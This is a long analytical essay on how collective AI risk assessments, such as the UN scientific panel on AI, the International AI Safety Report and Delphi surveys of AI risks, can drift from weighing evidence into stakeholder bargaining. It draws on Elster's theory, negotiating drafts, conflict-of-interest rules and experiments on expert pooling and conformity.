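# When collective AI risk assessments turn into stakeholder bargaining

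## What separates assessing a risk from bargaining over it

A collective risk assessment is a document in which a group of people set out how likely some harm is, how bad it would be, and how sure anyone can be about either. Governments usually ask for one when the evidence is scattered over fields that officials cannot follow closely and no single expert has the authority to settle the matter. AI is now a regular subject of these assessments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. An official facing this dilemma wants to know what the evidence supports, but the people who write and approve the assessment often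 have other concerns too, such as protecting an industry or securing money for a research programme.

Most evidence on how such pressures affect a finding comes from climate reports, Delphi panels and AI safety reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its scientists write a long technical document, the underlying report. Government delegates then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, consulting the scientists, until they agree on it.

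In a Delphi panel, experts answer a survey anonymously in rounds, seeing the group's answers and revising their own if they wish. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in late 2025 to ask 272 experts about 24 AI risks. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10%, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are.

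More than 100 experts contributed to the AI safety report by Bengio and colleagues. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed a draft, but the writers kept "full discretion" over the content.

### Arguing, bargaining and drift

Strictly speaking, an assessment is a judgement of what the available evidence supports, and with how much uncertainty. Bargaining means settling the wording of a text or a number by trading concessions, threatening to block agreement or splitting the difference, so the result depends on the parties' interests and power.

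The contrast goes back to the political theorist Jon Elster, whose *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) compared the convention that drafted the United States constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791. When delegates in either assembly argued, they made claims that others could test for truth or fairness. When they bargained, they made threats and promises, which listeners had to judge only by whether the speaker would carry them out. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* applies this distinction to Italy's constituent assembly of the 1940s and quotes Elster's explanation that discussion relies on the better argument, while bargaining relies on resources that make a threat believable.

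Unions and employers in wage talks spend much of their time discussing facts, such as the firm's finances or the expected inflation rate. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, observes that nobody can bargain over such facts, any more than over tomorrow's weather. The probability that an AI system will help someone build a weapon is also a fact of this kind, and no government can change it by making a concession. But delegates can bargain over the sentence that describes this probability. They can soften it, trade it for a sentence elsewhere or delete it, and a reader who sees only the final text cannot tell whether they did.

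Bargainers also don't say that they are bargaining. A threat works better when phrased as a warning, a statement about what will happen regardless of what the speaker does. Elster, writing in the Duke Law Journal in 1995, gives the case of Gunning Bedford, who told the Philadelphia convention that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Bedford denied any wish to intimidate and called this "a natural consequence". Bargainers likewise present their interests as principles. In the 1920s, Yale officials wanted fewer Jewish students but feared the scandal of an open quota, so they adopted geographical diversity as a goal, which cut admissions from New York. Elster points out that an argument that fits the speaker's interest too neatly arouses suspicion, so a clever party picks one that fits it loosely.

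Not every appeal to evidence disguises self-interest. Elster argues that if the public interest never moved anyone, nobody would gain by invoking it. But motives are still a poor way to tell assessment from bargaining. A delegate who objects that a sentence overstates the evidence may be right, protecting an industry, or quite possibly both.

Drift is a change in a finding that is explained by what the participants want rather than by evidence or clearer wording, whether or not the speakers are sincere. Bargaining is one cause of drift, but parties can also bargain over which topics a report should cover without altering any finding. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities "following extensive consultation", and so dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. That decision changed the report's scope without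 altering its findings.

Drift can also happen without bargaining. Constitution-makers who know that another body must ratify their text will adjust it in advance to that body's preferences, a pressure Elster calls a downstream constraint. Authors who expect a ministry to object can likewise soften a sentence before writing it down, so that no draft contains the stronger version. Some will not notice they are doing it. Elster cites Tocqueville's observation that political parties are less often insincere than people suppose, because they easily form temporary convictions that suit their interests at the time.

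### A test for drift

The working test is a counterfactual question: would the finding have changed if the interests had changed and the evidence had not?

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "current models give novices substantial help in making biological weapons". A government with a large AI industry asks for "may give some help in certain settings", and the authors agree. The change is drift if the original sentence would have survived with the same studies and the same authors but a government that had no AI industry. But suppose the government's scientists had noticed that the studies tested trained biologists and no novices. Then the sentence was wrong and needed correcting, whoever spotted the error. Interested parties can propose good corrections, and companies often will because they know their own systems best.

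Many revisions pass the test. The IPCC says its line-by-line discussion is meant to make each statement as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible, and delegates who ask what a phrase means serve that purpose. Experts on a Delphi panel also revise their answers, and Saeri and colleagues note that some first-round disagreement comes from misread definitions or thin reasoning, which people can correct in later rounds. An expert who moves from 5% to 15% after reading a colleague's reason has learned something. An expert who makes that change because most of the group chose 15% may also have learned something, if the others know things this expert does not, or may just have yielded to the group.

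A stakeholder is any government, company or group that gains or loses from what a report contains. Stakeholders' interests can bias a risk estimate in either direction. A company gains from a low estimate, while an institute funded by grants to study a danger gains from a high one.

One objection is that evidence and interest cannot be separated, since every assessment contains choices that evidence does not settle. In the Delphi study, one such choice was the scale, which counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harms such as "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues concede that these anchors may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could push individual risks across the 10% line. A party that won a change in the scale could therefore alter the headline count of 18 risks out of 24 without changing anyone's beliefs.

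The objection is right that people with different values may reasonably negotiate over what "catastrophic" should mean. But it doesn't justify negotiating over how probable the catastrophe is once they have fixed the meaning. The test still applies to that probability, and it also catches hidden bargaining over the definition, where someone changes it after seeing the results in order to change the headline.

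### Why a compromise is not a pooling of evidence

A small calculation shows why the middle position is often not the natural way to use everybody's knowledge, although panel members sometimes defend it on that ground.

Two experts both start by giving some harm a 10% probability. Each then studies a separate body of evidence and arrives at 30%. They compare estimates, find that they agree, and report 30%. The reported figure should be higher, because each expert's 30% reflects only one of the two bodies of evidence, and both raised the estimate.

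The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

- The shared starting point of 10% is odds of 1/9.
- Each expert's 30% is odds of 3/7.
- Each body of evidence therefore multiplied the odds by (3/7) ÷ (1/9) = 27/7, or about 3.9. This factor is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the harm is coming than if it is not.
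- Both together give 1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49, which is a probability of 81/130, or about 62%.

The general rule, given by Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) in *Every pooling rule has its world*, is to multiply the experts' odds and divide out the shared prior odds once. Skipping the division here would wrongly give about 16%, below either expert's estimate, because the low prior would count twice.

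The answer of 62% depends on the two bodies of evidence being independent of each other, whether or not the harm is coming. If both experts had read the same study, 30% would be exactly right. Other cases come out differently again, and the midpoint is right only by luck:

| What the two experts hold (both start at 10%) | Their answers | Evidence combined | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, both pointing up | 30% and 30% | 62% | 30% |
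| The same evidence, read twice | 30% and 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One has evidence, the other has none | 30% and 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Independent evidence of equal strength, pointing opposite ways | 30% and 3% | 10% | 16% |

In the third row, the second expert knows nothing that the first does not, so averaging their estimates cancels half of the increase that the evidence justified.

Real panels fall somewhere between the first two rows, since experts on AI read many of the same papers and test results. Even evidence that looks separate can overlap. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two experts each see one flip of a coin of unknown bias land heads. Each expert's probability that tomorrow's flip will land heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw different flips, the right combined probability is 3/4. Multiplying their odds would give 4/5, which is too high because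 both flips are evidence about the same bias. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) addresses this by weighting each expert's report and lowering the weight where the evidence may be correlated.

Tammet and colleagues show that a weighted average is correct when each estimate holds under a different interpretation of the situation and only one interpretation can be true. The right formula therefore depends on how the experts arrived at their estimates, which is a question of fact. A panel that picks the midpoint because everyone can accept it has not considered how the estimates were made.

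Negotiators can do the same with words. In the Italian assembly, Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to declare marriage indissoluble, and the left refused. According to Damele, the two sides settled on a draft that called the family a "natural society", a phrase each could interpret in its own way. That may be a good compromise for a constitution, since people who disagree have to live under one text, but a risk assessment that uses such a phrase loses the information its readers wanted.

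### Conditions that favour drift

Nobody bargains over a weather forecast, because its exact wording matters little, no one can block it, and everyone knows by the next evening whether it rained. Most of these safeguards against bargaining are weaker in risk assessments written for governments, and assessments of AI risk are more exposed to bargaining than most.

Wording matters most when duties depend on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points to two examples. A Californian law, SB 53, obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic risk", and company safety frameworks can trigger a pause in deployment once a model crosses a capability threshold. Many of those thresholds are phrases such as "meaningful uplift", with no number attached. Vague wording is a problem when the stakes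 are high, because parties can stretch it a long way before it contradicts any measurement. Numerical thresholds also vary. California's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Delphi panel's is 20,000 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for damage.

When a single participant can veto a sentence or a whole report, the text shifts towards whatever the most reluctant participant will accept. Participating governments have this power over IPCC summaries, which need their agreement. The *International AI Safety Report* gives no participant a formal veto, which is the clearest way AI assessments can avoid this pattern. Informal leverage remains, because a government can withdraw its nominee or its endorsement, and a company can decline to share test results that nobody else holds.

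Deadlines give more bargaining power to whoever minds least if there is no report. Elster lists time and the ability to hold out among the resources that make threats credible. Summits set the deadlines for AI risk assessments. The first full edition of the safety report came out in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* page, a month before leaders met in Paris. The second appeared in February 2026, in time for the summit in India.

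Trading concessions also requires more than one issue. Spain's constitution-makers reached broad consensus in 1978 by exchanging concessions on the Church, the provinces and economic policy. In Czechoslovakia, the single question of the federation dominated and, on Elster's account, left nothing to exchange. A report on general-purpose AI is closer to the Spanish case because it covers subjects from biological weapons to labour markets to models that anyone can download. A government that cares greatly about one chapter may care little about another, so trades are possible, although this is not evidence that any have taken place.

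AI risk differs most sharply from other risks in that no outcome will soon show who was right. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, as Jackson and colleagues note, and waiting for them to validate the models would defeat the purpose. Saeri and colleagues accordingly caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Even when a forecast's deadline passes, the result may provide little evidence. If one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% and another at 30%, and none occurs, the result favours the first expert by odds of only 9 to 7, which is hardly enough to discredit anyone who shaded their estimate up or down.

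Findings about what AI systems can do are easier to check. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, anyone with access to the models could test the claim. If assessments drift into bargaining because their findings go unchecked, this should happen less in chapters on capabilities than in those on rare and severe harms, where readers depend most on the authors' judgement.

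## Setting the mandate and choosing the panel

Governments can settle much of an assessment before its authors start reviewing the evidence. Whoever writes the mandate decides which questions the authors may answer, and whoever picks the authors affects which evidence they know and take seriously. Outsiders can follow this stage unusually closely for AI because the United Nations published several drafts of the resolution that created its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel has 40 experts and reports once a year.

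### What resolution 79/325 fixed

In resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments in the UN General Assembly asked the panel for an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel synthesises existing research and does none of its own, though it may add short thematic briefs. Its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

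The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its authors may therefore describe how well a licensing scheme has worked, but may not urge anyone to adopt one. Negotiators added the word "non-prescriptive" only in June 2025, according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy.

Governments also barred the panel from work on military AI, and they widened the restriction as they negotiated. The 4 June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only recalled that an earlier agreement concerned the non-military domain. By 17 July the text confined "the activities of the Panel" to that domain. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, had warned in June that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian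 and military uses. The panel has since interpreted the limit fairly narrowly. Its preliminary report leaves out military applications but covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, which criminals can also launch. The omission of military applications does not imply that autonomous weapons pose little risk.

The fiercest argument was over who would choose the panel's members. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* covers the first version of the resolution, and CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* covers the next. The later texts are public.

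| Version (2025) | Who chooses the members |
|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts to lead the work, and the General Assembly elects 40 advisers |
| 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members. States nominate half of the committee and the Secretary-General appoints the other half |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names, giving "due consideration" to nominations from states and others, and the Assembly appoints them |
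| 24 June | As on 4 June, with at most two members of any nationality |
| 17 July | No mention of state nominations and no nationality cap, but at most two members from one institution |
| 26 August (adopted) | State nominations return, with at most two members per nationality or institution |

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any such channel. The May draft included one, a new Assembly body that would discuss the panel's work twice a year and give it input, but it had been removed by June.

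The Costa Rican and Spanish diplomats running the talks said in a letter published by the United Nations (2025) that they had built the June draft from states' own edits and, where states diverged, from "bridging proposals". In July, Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish colleague put what they called the final draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects in time. Governments had until one o'clock the next afternoon to object. The version that governments adopted five weeks later restored state nominations and the nationality cap.

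This was bargaining, but there was no finding yet for anyone to distort. The questions governments left unsettled may matter more. Oweke says they could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report approval and decision-making. The resolution on AI does not specify who should write such rules for the panel. It also does not mention scientific disagreement, although the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the mandate as documenting "consensus and disagreements". The panel had to work out for itself how to handle disagreements among its members.

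### What governments asked for in June 2026

On 19 June 2026, twelve days before their preliminary report was due, the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. About 35 delegations spoke, and an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), records what they wanted.

India's delegate called for "strict adherence" to the mandate, which reflected a "carefully negotiated balance". The delegate wanted the panel to avoid prescribing policy and to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI.

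The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked instead whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", including on financing and technology transfer. India had endorsed the bloc's statement before making its own. China also hoped for recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable".

Russia wanted a politically neutral text that covered only non-military AI, but said in the same speech that the panel should focus primarily on the interests of "the global majority". Morocco asked the panel to name the gap between countries with and without AI and "tell us how to close it". South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", while France urged the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm.

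The European Union mostly asked about procedure. It wanted to know how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also asked how the panel settled scientific disagreements and how the report would present them. The United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. Requests like these are easier to defend than requests about content, because a government can make them without knowing whether the answer will help or hurt it.

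Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations, since otherwise it "would be very quickly politicized". Avoiding recommendations is hard in practice. Ressa had already come close to giving advice by telling the meeting that, according to the report, "the window to act is open".

These speeches came so close to publication that they are very unlikely to have changed the preliminary report, and there is no evidence that the panel altered a finding to please anyone. The first full annual report, due in 2027, is more open to such pressure. Its authors now know what each bloc wants, and under the resolution the General Assembly may decide on the panel's future at a review during its 2027–28 session. This puts the authors under what Elster calls a downstream constraint.

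### When balance is a standard and when it is a quota

Almost every delegation that criticises an assessment calls it unbalanced, but delegations can mean two different things by this. Balance is a scientific standard when it describes how authors weigh the evidence on a single question. If nine sound studies find that an AI tutor helps pupils and one finds that it doesn't, a balanced paragraph reports a probable benefit, because giving each side half the space would mislead readers.

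Benefits and risks are separate questions, though, and a government may reasonably want answers to both. A chapter on AI in farming takes only pages and writing time away from a chapter on cyberattacks. India's request for equal attention was about scope, and the resolution, which names opportunities as well as risks, supports it.

A requirement to give risks and benefits equal attention becomes a quota if it is applied to the conclusions. Authors might then feel obliged to pair each serious risk with a benefit of similar size, or to drop an alarming finding because they have no comparable benefit to report. A commissioner can check for this by asking whether the authors would be free to report that the evidence is lopsided. If they would, the mandate only requires them to examine both sides.

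Geographic balance serves both scientific and political purposes. There is a good scientific case for it, because research from developing countries remains scarce, as Indonesia's delegate pointed out, and a member who works in Uganda may know of failures that nobody in California has measured. But the resolution limits membership by nationality. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. A rule written purely for scientific reasons would select for experience of a region, a language or a type of evidence, especially since Ressa says many members live in one country and move between others. The nationality cap does give more governments a reason to accept the report, which is a useful political benefit but does not make any finding more accurate.

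### Letting governments approve the outline

Bengio told the Assembly that the panel's members chose the report's seven themes themselves. IPCC authors must instead follow an outline that experts draft at a scoping meeting and governments approve by consensus, chapter by chapter, before the authors are selected.

Governments have used this power in the IPCC's seventh assessment. In Hangzhou in early 2025, they approved outlines for the three main reports but could not agree on when to publish them. European governments and small island states, among others, wanted the reports in time for the 2028 global stocktake, in which countries review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. China, India and Saudi Arabia were among those who objected that a faster schedule would leave too little time for research and authors from developing countries. Governments again failed to agree on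 a schedule in Lima that October. In Hangzhou they had also deadlocked over the outline of a separate guide to measuring carbon removal, largely over whether it should cover removal from the oceans.

Each camp had a reasonable scientific argument for the date that suited it. More time would probably bring in more research from poorer countries, but it would also keep the findings out of a negotiation where they might be unwelcome. If that was the reason for the delay, authors cannot repair the damage later, because a report that arrives after a decision cannot inform it, just as a topic without a chapter produces no findings. In June 2026, Oweke blamed the politicisation of climate change for making IPCC approvals increasingly difficult.

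The UN's AI panel avoids a fight over dates because the resolution requires a report every year, but this makes the work rushed. The members took office in February 2026 and had to deliver a report by July, while an IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years and an IPBES assessment takes about three.

Choosing their own themes has also left the members open to criticism. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth, and that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters or because of who was on the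 panel. Dignum had supported creating the panel as a member of the UN advisory body that proposed it.

### State nominees and independent members

Under the resolution, members serve "in their personal capacity", meaning they take no instructions from a government or employer, but the Secretary-General must consider states' nominees when choosing them. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, government nominees give technical feedback on a text that others write.

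More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres explains that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Assembly then voted on the Secretary-General's 40 names as a single list on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

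Voting on a whole list makes it harder to trade one candidate for another in the Assembly. Any government that wanted to influence the choice had to do so earlier, during the review. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. But the main US objection was that the panel was a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, so a more open selection would probably not have won the US vote.

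Ukraine objected to one panel member, the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said that he helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. If such posts are a problem, the concern also applies to other members. The same page lists a Japanese member who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Serving in a personal capacity frees these members from instructions, but they still have the same employers when the report comes out.

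### Disclosure, recusal, donors and staff

The 4 June draft of the United Nations text encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. By 24 June, negotiators had made disclosure mandatory but had removed those adjectives. This looks like a trade, although the drafts do not show who asked for which change. The final wording still covers any interest that "may affect impartiality or independence", and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require disclosures to be published or members with conflicts to step aside.

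Other bodies go further. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, that the World Health Organization (WHO) discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and that the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential forms. All three can also limit an expert's role because of a conflict. The medicines agency can keep an expert out of a discussion or vote on a particular product, the WHO can exclude someone from part or all of a meeting, and the IPCC can refuse to appoint anyone whose conflict it cannot resolve. The IPCC's policy also distinguishes conflicts from bias. Under that policy, a scientist who holds a strong view but gains nothing from it has no conflict, and the IPCC deals with such views by mixing perspectives within author teams.

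Recusal works better for a medicines regulator than for an AI panel. An expert who has worked for one drug company can sit out decisions on that company's drugs. An employee of a large AI developer would have to sit out most of the report, because they have a stake in the chapters on capabilities, labour, security and concentration of power. A commissioner who wants that person's knowledge may do better to invite them as a witness or reviewer. The same should apply to academics whose institutes depend on grants to study AI dangers.

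Funding raises similar questions about the whole panel. Governments told the UN to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. According to Tucker and colleagues, the preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. In September 2026, Ahmed alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

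The arrangement is awkward even if every donor behaves perfectly. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding the panel's in-person meetings just before they set out what they hoped to read. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling or ring-fencing the money so that nobody can connect one government's support with a particular output.

The secretariat matters because its staff organise meetings, handle drafts and offer "substantive support" when the members ask for it. Oweke says governments did not want to entrust it to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking funds and sometimes give self-serving advice. The resolution therefore called for support from across the UN system. The Office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. These same three bodies screened the candidates for the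 panel. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Tucker and colleagues still want a firewall because the Office has its own policy mandate.

### Giving stakeholders seats on the board

One large assessment gave interested parties a role in governing it rather than keeping them at a distance. The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) from 2005 to 2008 to find out how farming research could reduce hunger and poverty. About 400 experts wrote it under a director, Robert Watson, who was a former chair of the IPCC. Its governing bureau included governments, companies such as Syngenta and BASF, farmers' organisations and campaign groups such as Greenpeace, in the hope that everyone who helped steer the report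 would accept it.

Syngenta and other biotechnology companies pulled out of the assessment some months before it ended, complaining that the drafts overemphasized the risks of genetically modified crops and understated their benefits. When governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008, most approved the summary, but the United States, Canada and Australia would not approve it in full. They said they could not accept all of its assertions. The main disputes were over trade and biotechnology.

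The walkout alone doesn't show whether the assessment withstood industry pressure or was captured by campaigners. A company has reason to leave if the evidence goes against it, and also if its opponents are distorting the evidence. One sentence in the summary reported yield gains of 10–33% from modified crops in some places and declines in others. That may be a fair account of mixed data or a compromise between two camps, and a reader would have to go back to the studies to find out which.

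Board seats also gave the companies leverage they would otherwise have lacked. A board member can resign in public and weaken the report's legitimacy, while a reviewer whose comments the authors reject can only complain.

### Choices open to a commissioner

Someone commissioning an AI assessment has to make several of these decisions before inviting any authors, and most of them involve a real cost:

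- Governments can propose questions without approving the outline. The authors then need to publish why they took up some questions and declined others, or they will face the criticism that the UN panel faced. If governments insist on approving the outline, the commissioner should fix the publication date first, so that nobody can bargain over it.
- A commissioner who has to exclude a subject, such as military AI, can state the exclusion beside every overall estimate of risk. This may annoy the governments that wanted the exclusion, but it keeps readers from mistaking a partial total for a complete one.
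- Interested parties can serve as board members, authors, reviewers or witnesses. Their knowledge is useful in all four roles, while their power to hold up the report is greatest on the board and smallest as witnesses.
- Publishing members' interests will put off some good candidates, particularly from companies. Keeping them confidential spares the candidates but asks the public to trust a committee it cannot check.
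- Multi-year pooled funding costs donors some visibility and may therefore bring in less money. It also means that the authors need not ask for more while they are still drafting.
- If the commissioner can end the panel, the date of that decision matters. A review shortly after a major report invites the authors to write with it in mind, whereas a fixed term that outlasts the report gives them less reason to.

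## Running a Delphi panel without forcing agreement

When a panel tries to reach a finding in an ordinary meeting, senior or talkative members tend to sway the others, and people find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in public. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s to reduce these problems. Members answer anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a superior openly, but they also see the group's answers, which puts pressure on them too.

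### How the procedure works

Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, call Delphi more of an art than a science, and panels differ in the details. Most follow these steps:

1. The organisers write a questionnaire and try it out. Saeri and colleagues had six people think aloud while filling in their survey of AI risks, and then raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion.
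2. Members answer alone. The organisers usually know who they are, but the other members do not.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, known as controlled feedback. It may contain an average, a chart of the spread, the members' written reasons, or all of these.
4. Members answer again and may keep or change what they said.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps until they meet a stopping rule. This can be a fixed number of rounds, a set level of agreement, or a point at which answers no longer change much.
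6. The organisers publish a summary of the group's answers, such as a median with a measure of spread.

None of these steps requires agreement. Organisers add that requirement if they keep running rounds until enough panellists agree, or if they publish only the items panellists agreed on.

### Closer to the truth or closer to each other

Answers in a Delphi panel nearly always converge. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most of RAND's tests, a wide initial spread of answers narrowed with each round. This convergence alone is not evidence that the answers are accurate.

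Three experts put the probability of some harm at 5%, 10% and 45%, an average of 20%. Suppose the evidence really supports 10%. After seeing the average, some of them move halfway towards it:

| Who moves | New estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5%, 15%, 32.5% | 20% |
| Only the expert at 45% | 5%, 10%, 32.5% | 15.8% |
| Only the experts at 5% and 10% | 12.5%, 15%, 45% | 24.2% |

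When experts revise their estimates toward the group average, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks, but the average becomes more accurate only when the expert furthest from the truth gives way. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way, the average doesn't change and the panel only looks more certain.

Experiments suggest that the panellists who change their estimates are fairly often the ones who should. Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), compared Delphi with a simple average of estimates that people made once, alone. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two, but it had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. These counts don't show how large the differences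 were, and the laboratory versions often differed from real Delphi panels in who took part and what feedback they saw.

Woudenberg was more pessimistic in *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991). He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and attributed the consensus mainly to pressure to conform, conveyed to each member through the group statistics. The two reviews disagree about accuracy, but even if a panel improves on a one-off average, much of its agreement can still come from conformity.

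In an experiment by Klaus Brockhoff, included in Linstone and Turoff's book, German banking staff in groups of five to eleven answered factual questions and made forecasts over five rounds. The spread of answers narrowed between the first and last rounds in 80–100% of cases, depending on the group and the type of question, but accuracy did not improve as consistently. On factual questions, three of the four groups had their smallest average error in the third round, and on forecasts the best round varied. The differences between rounds were not statistically significant. The worst group forecasts clustered in the first round, so one chance to revise probably helped, but Brockhoff saw no good reason to go beyond three rounds.

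Later experiments tested who revises their answers after seeing other people's. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions five times each. When students saw other people's answers, their own became more similar, but the group's average did not become more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that averages could improve when people saw the answers of a few peers, because the less accurate people revised more. When everyone could see one person's answer, the group's answers moved towards that person's instead.

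Participants in such experiments have no reason to prefer one answer to another, but members of an AI risk panel often do. A panelist who refuses to change their answer may know more than the others or may simply have more at stake, and the average in the last row of the table above is the same either way.

### What happened when organisers lied to a panel

Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* that people in the minority moved towards the majority opinion even when it was wrong. Thirty years earlier, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer had tested the influence of group opinion by using a made-up majority view.

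Scheibe and colleagues had 21 participants rate the importance of nine goals for a new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers altered the chart and average for one goal (keeping construction and running costs low) and sent them out without any written reasons. Several participants moved towards the false average in the second round. The participants then saw the genuine second-round results, and the researchers describe the third-round ratings as similar to the first, with a slight lasting shift.

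Their own figures imply a larger shift. They measured change between rounds by adding up the differences in how many people chose each rating, then halving the total because each person who moves changes two counts. On this measure, the ratings for the cost goal changed by the equivalent of eight people moving after the false feedback and three after the true feedback. Even if all three moves reversed earlier ones, the first and third rounds would still differ by at least five people out of 21. The false chart may not explain all of that difference, because ratings for other goals also moved and no comparison group saw honest feedback.

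Participants whose final answers were closest to the most common ones tended to be less satisfied with the process and to have learned less from the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues could not tell which caused which, but they suspected that anonymity had let some people "capitulate, but only on paper". They also blamed the fast pace, which left participants little time to write reasons. As a result, most of the feedback consisted of charts, from which people could see that they were in a minority but not why they might be mistaken.

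A commissioner who takes this kind of agreement at face value may later find the experts disowning it, even though nobody bargained over anything.

### Stopping when answers are stable

Scheibe and colleagues proposed using their measure of change as a stopping rule. They divided the number of moves by the number of participants and treated anything under 15% as stable, since about that proportion of the people already at the most common rating moved anyway. For one goal, safety, the changes in successive rounds were:

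- First to second round: the differences added up to 12, which makes six moves among 21 people, or 28.6%.
- Second to third round: the differences added up to 4, which makes two moves, or 9.5%.

By the third round, answers were stable for eight of the nine goals, including the cost goal, so a stable answer can still reflect bad feedback. *The Delphi Technique* (1986), a separate six-round test, found that groups became stable after the fourth round.

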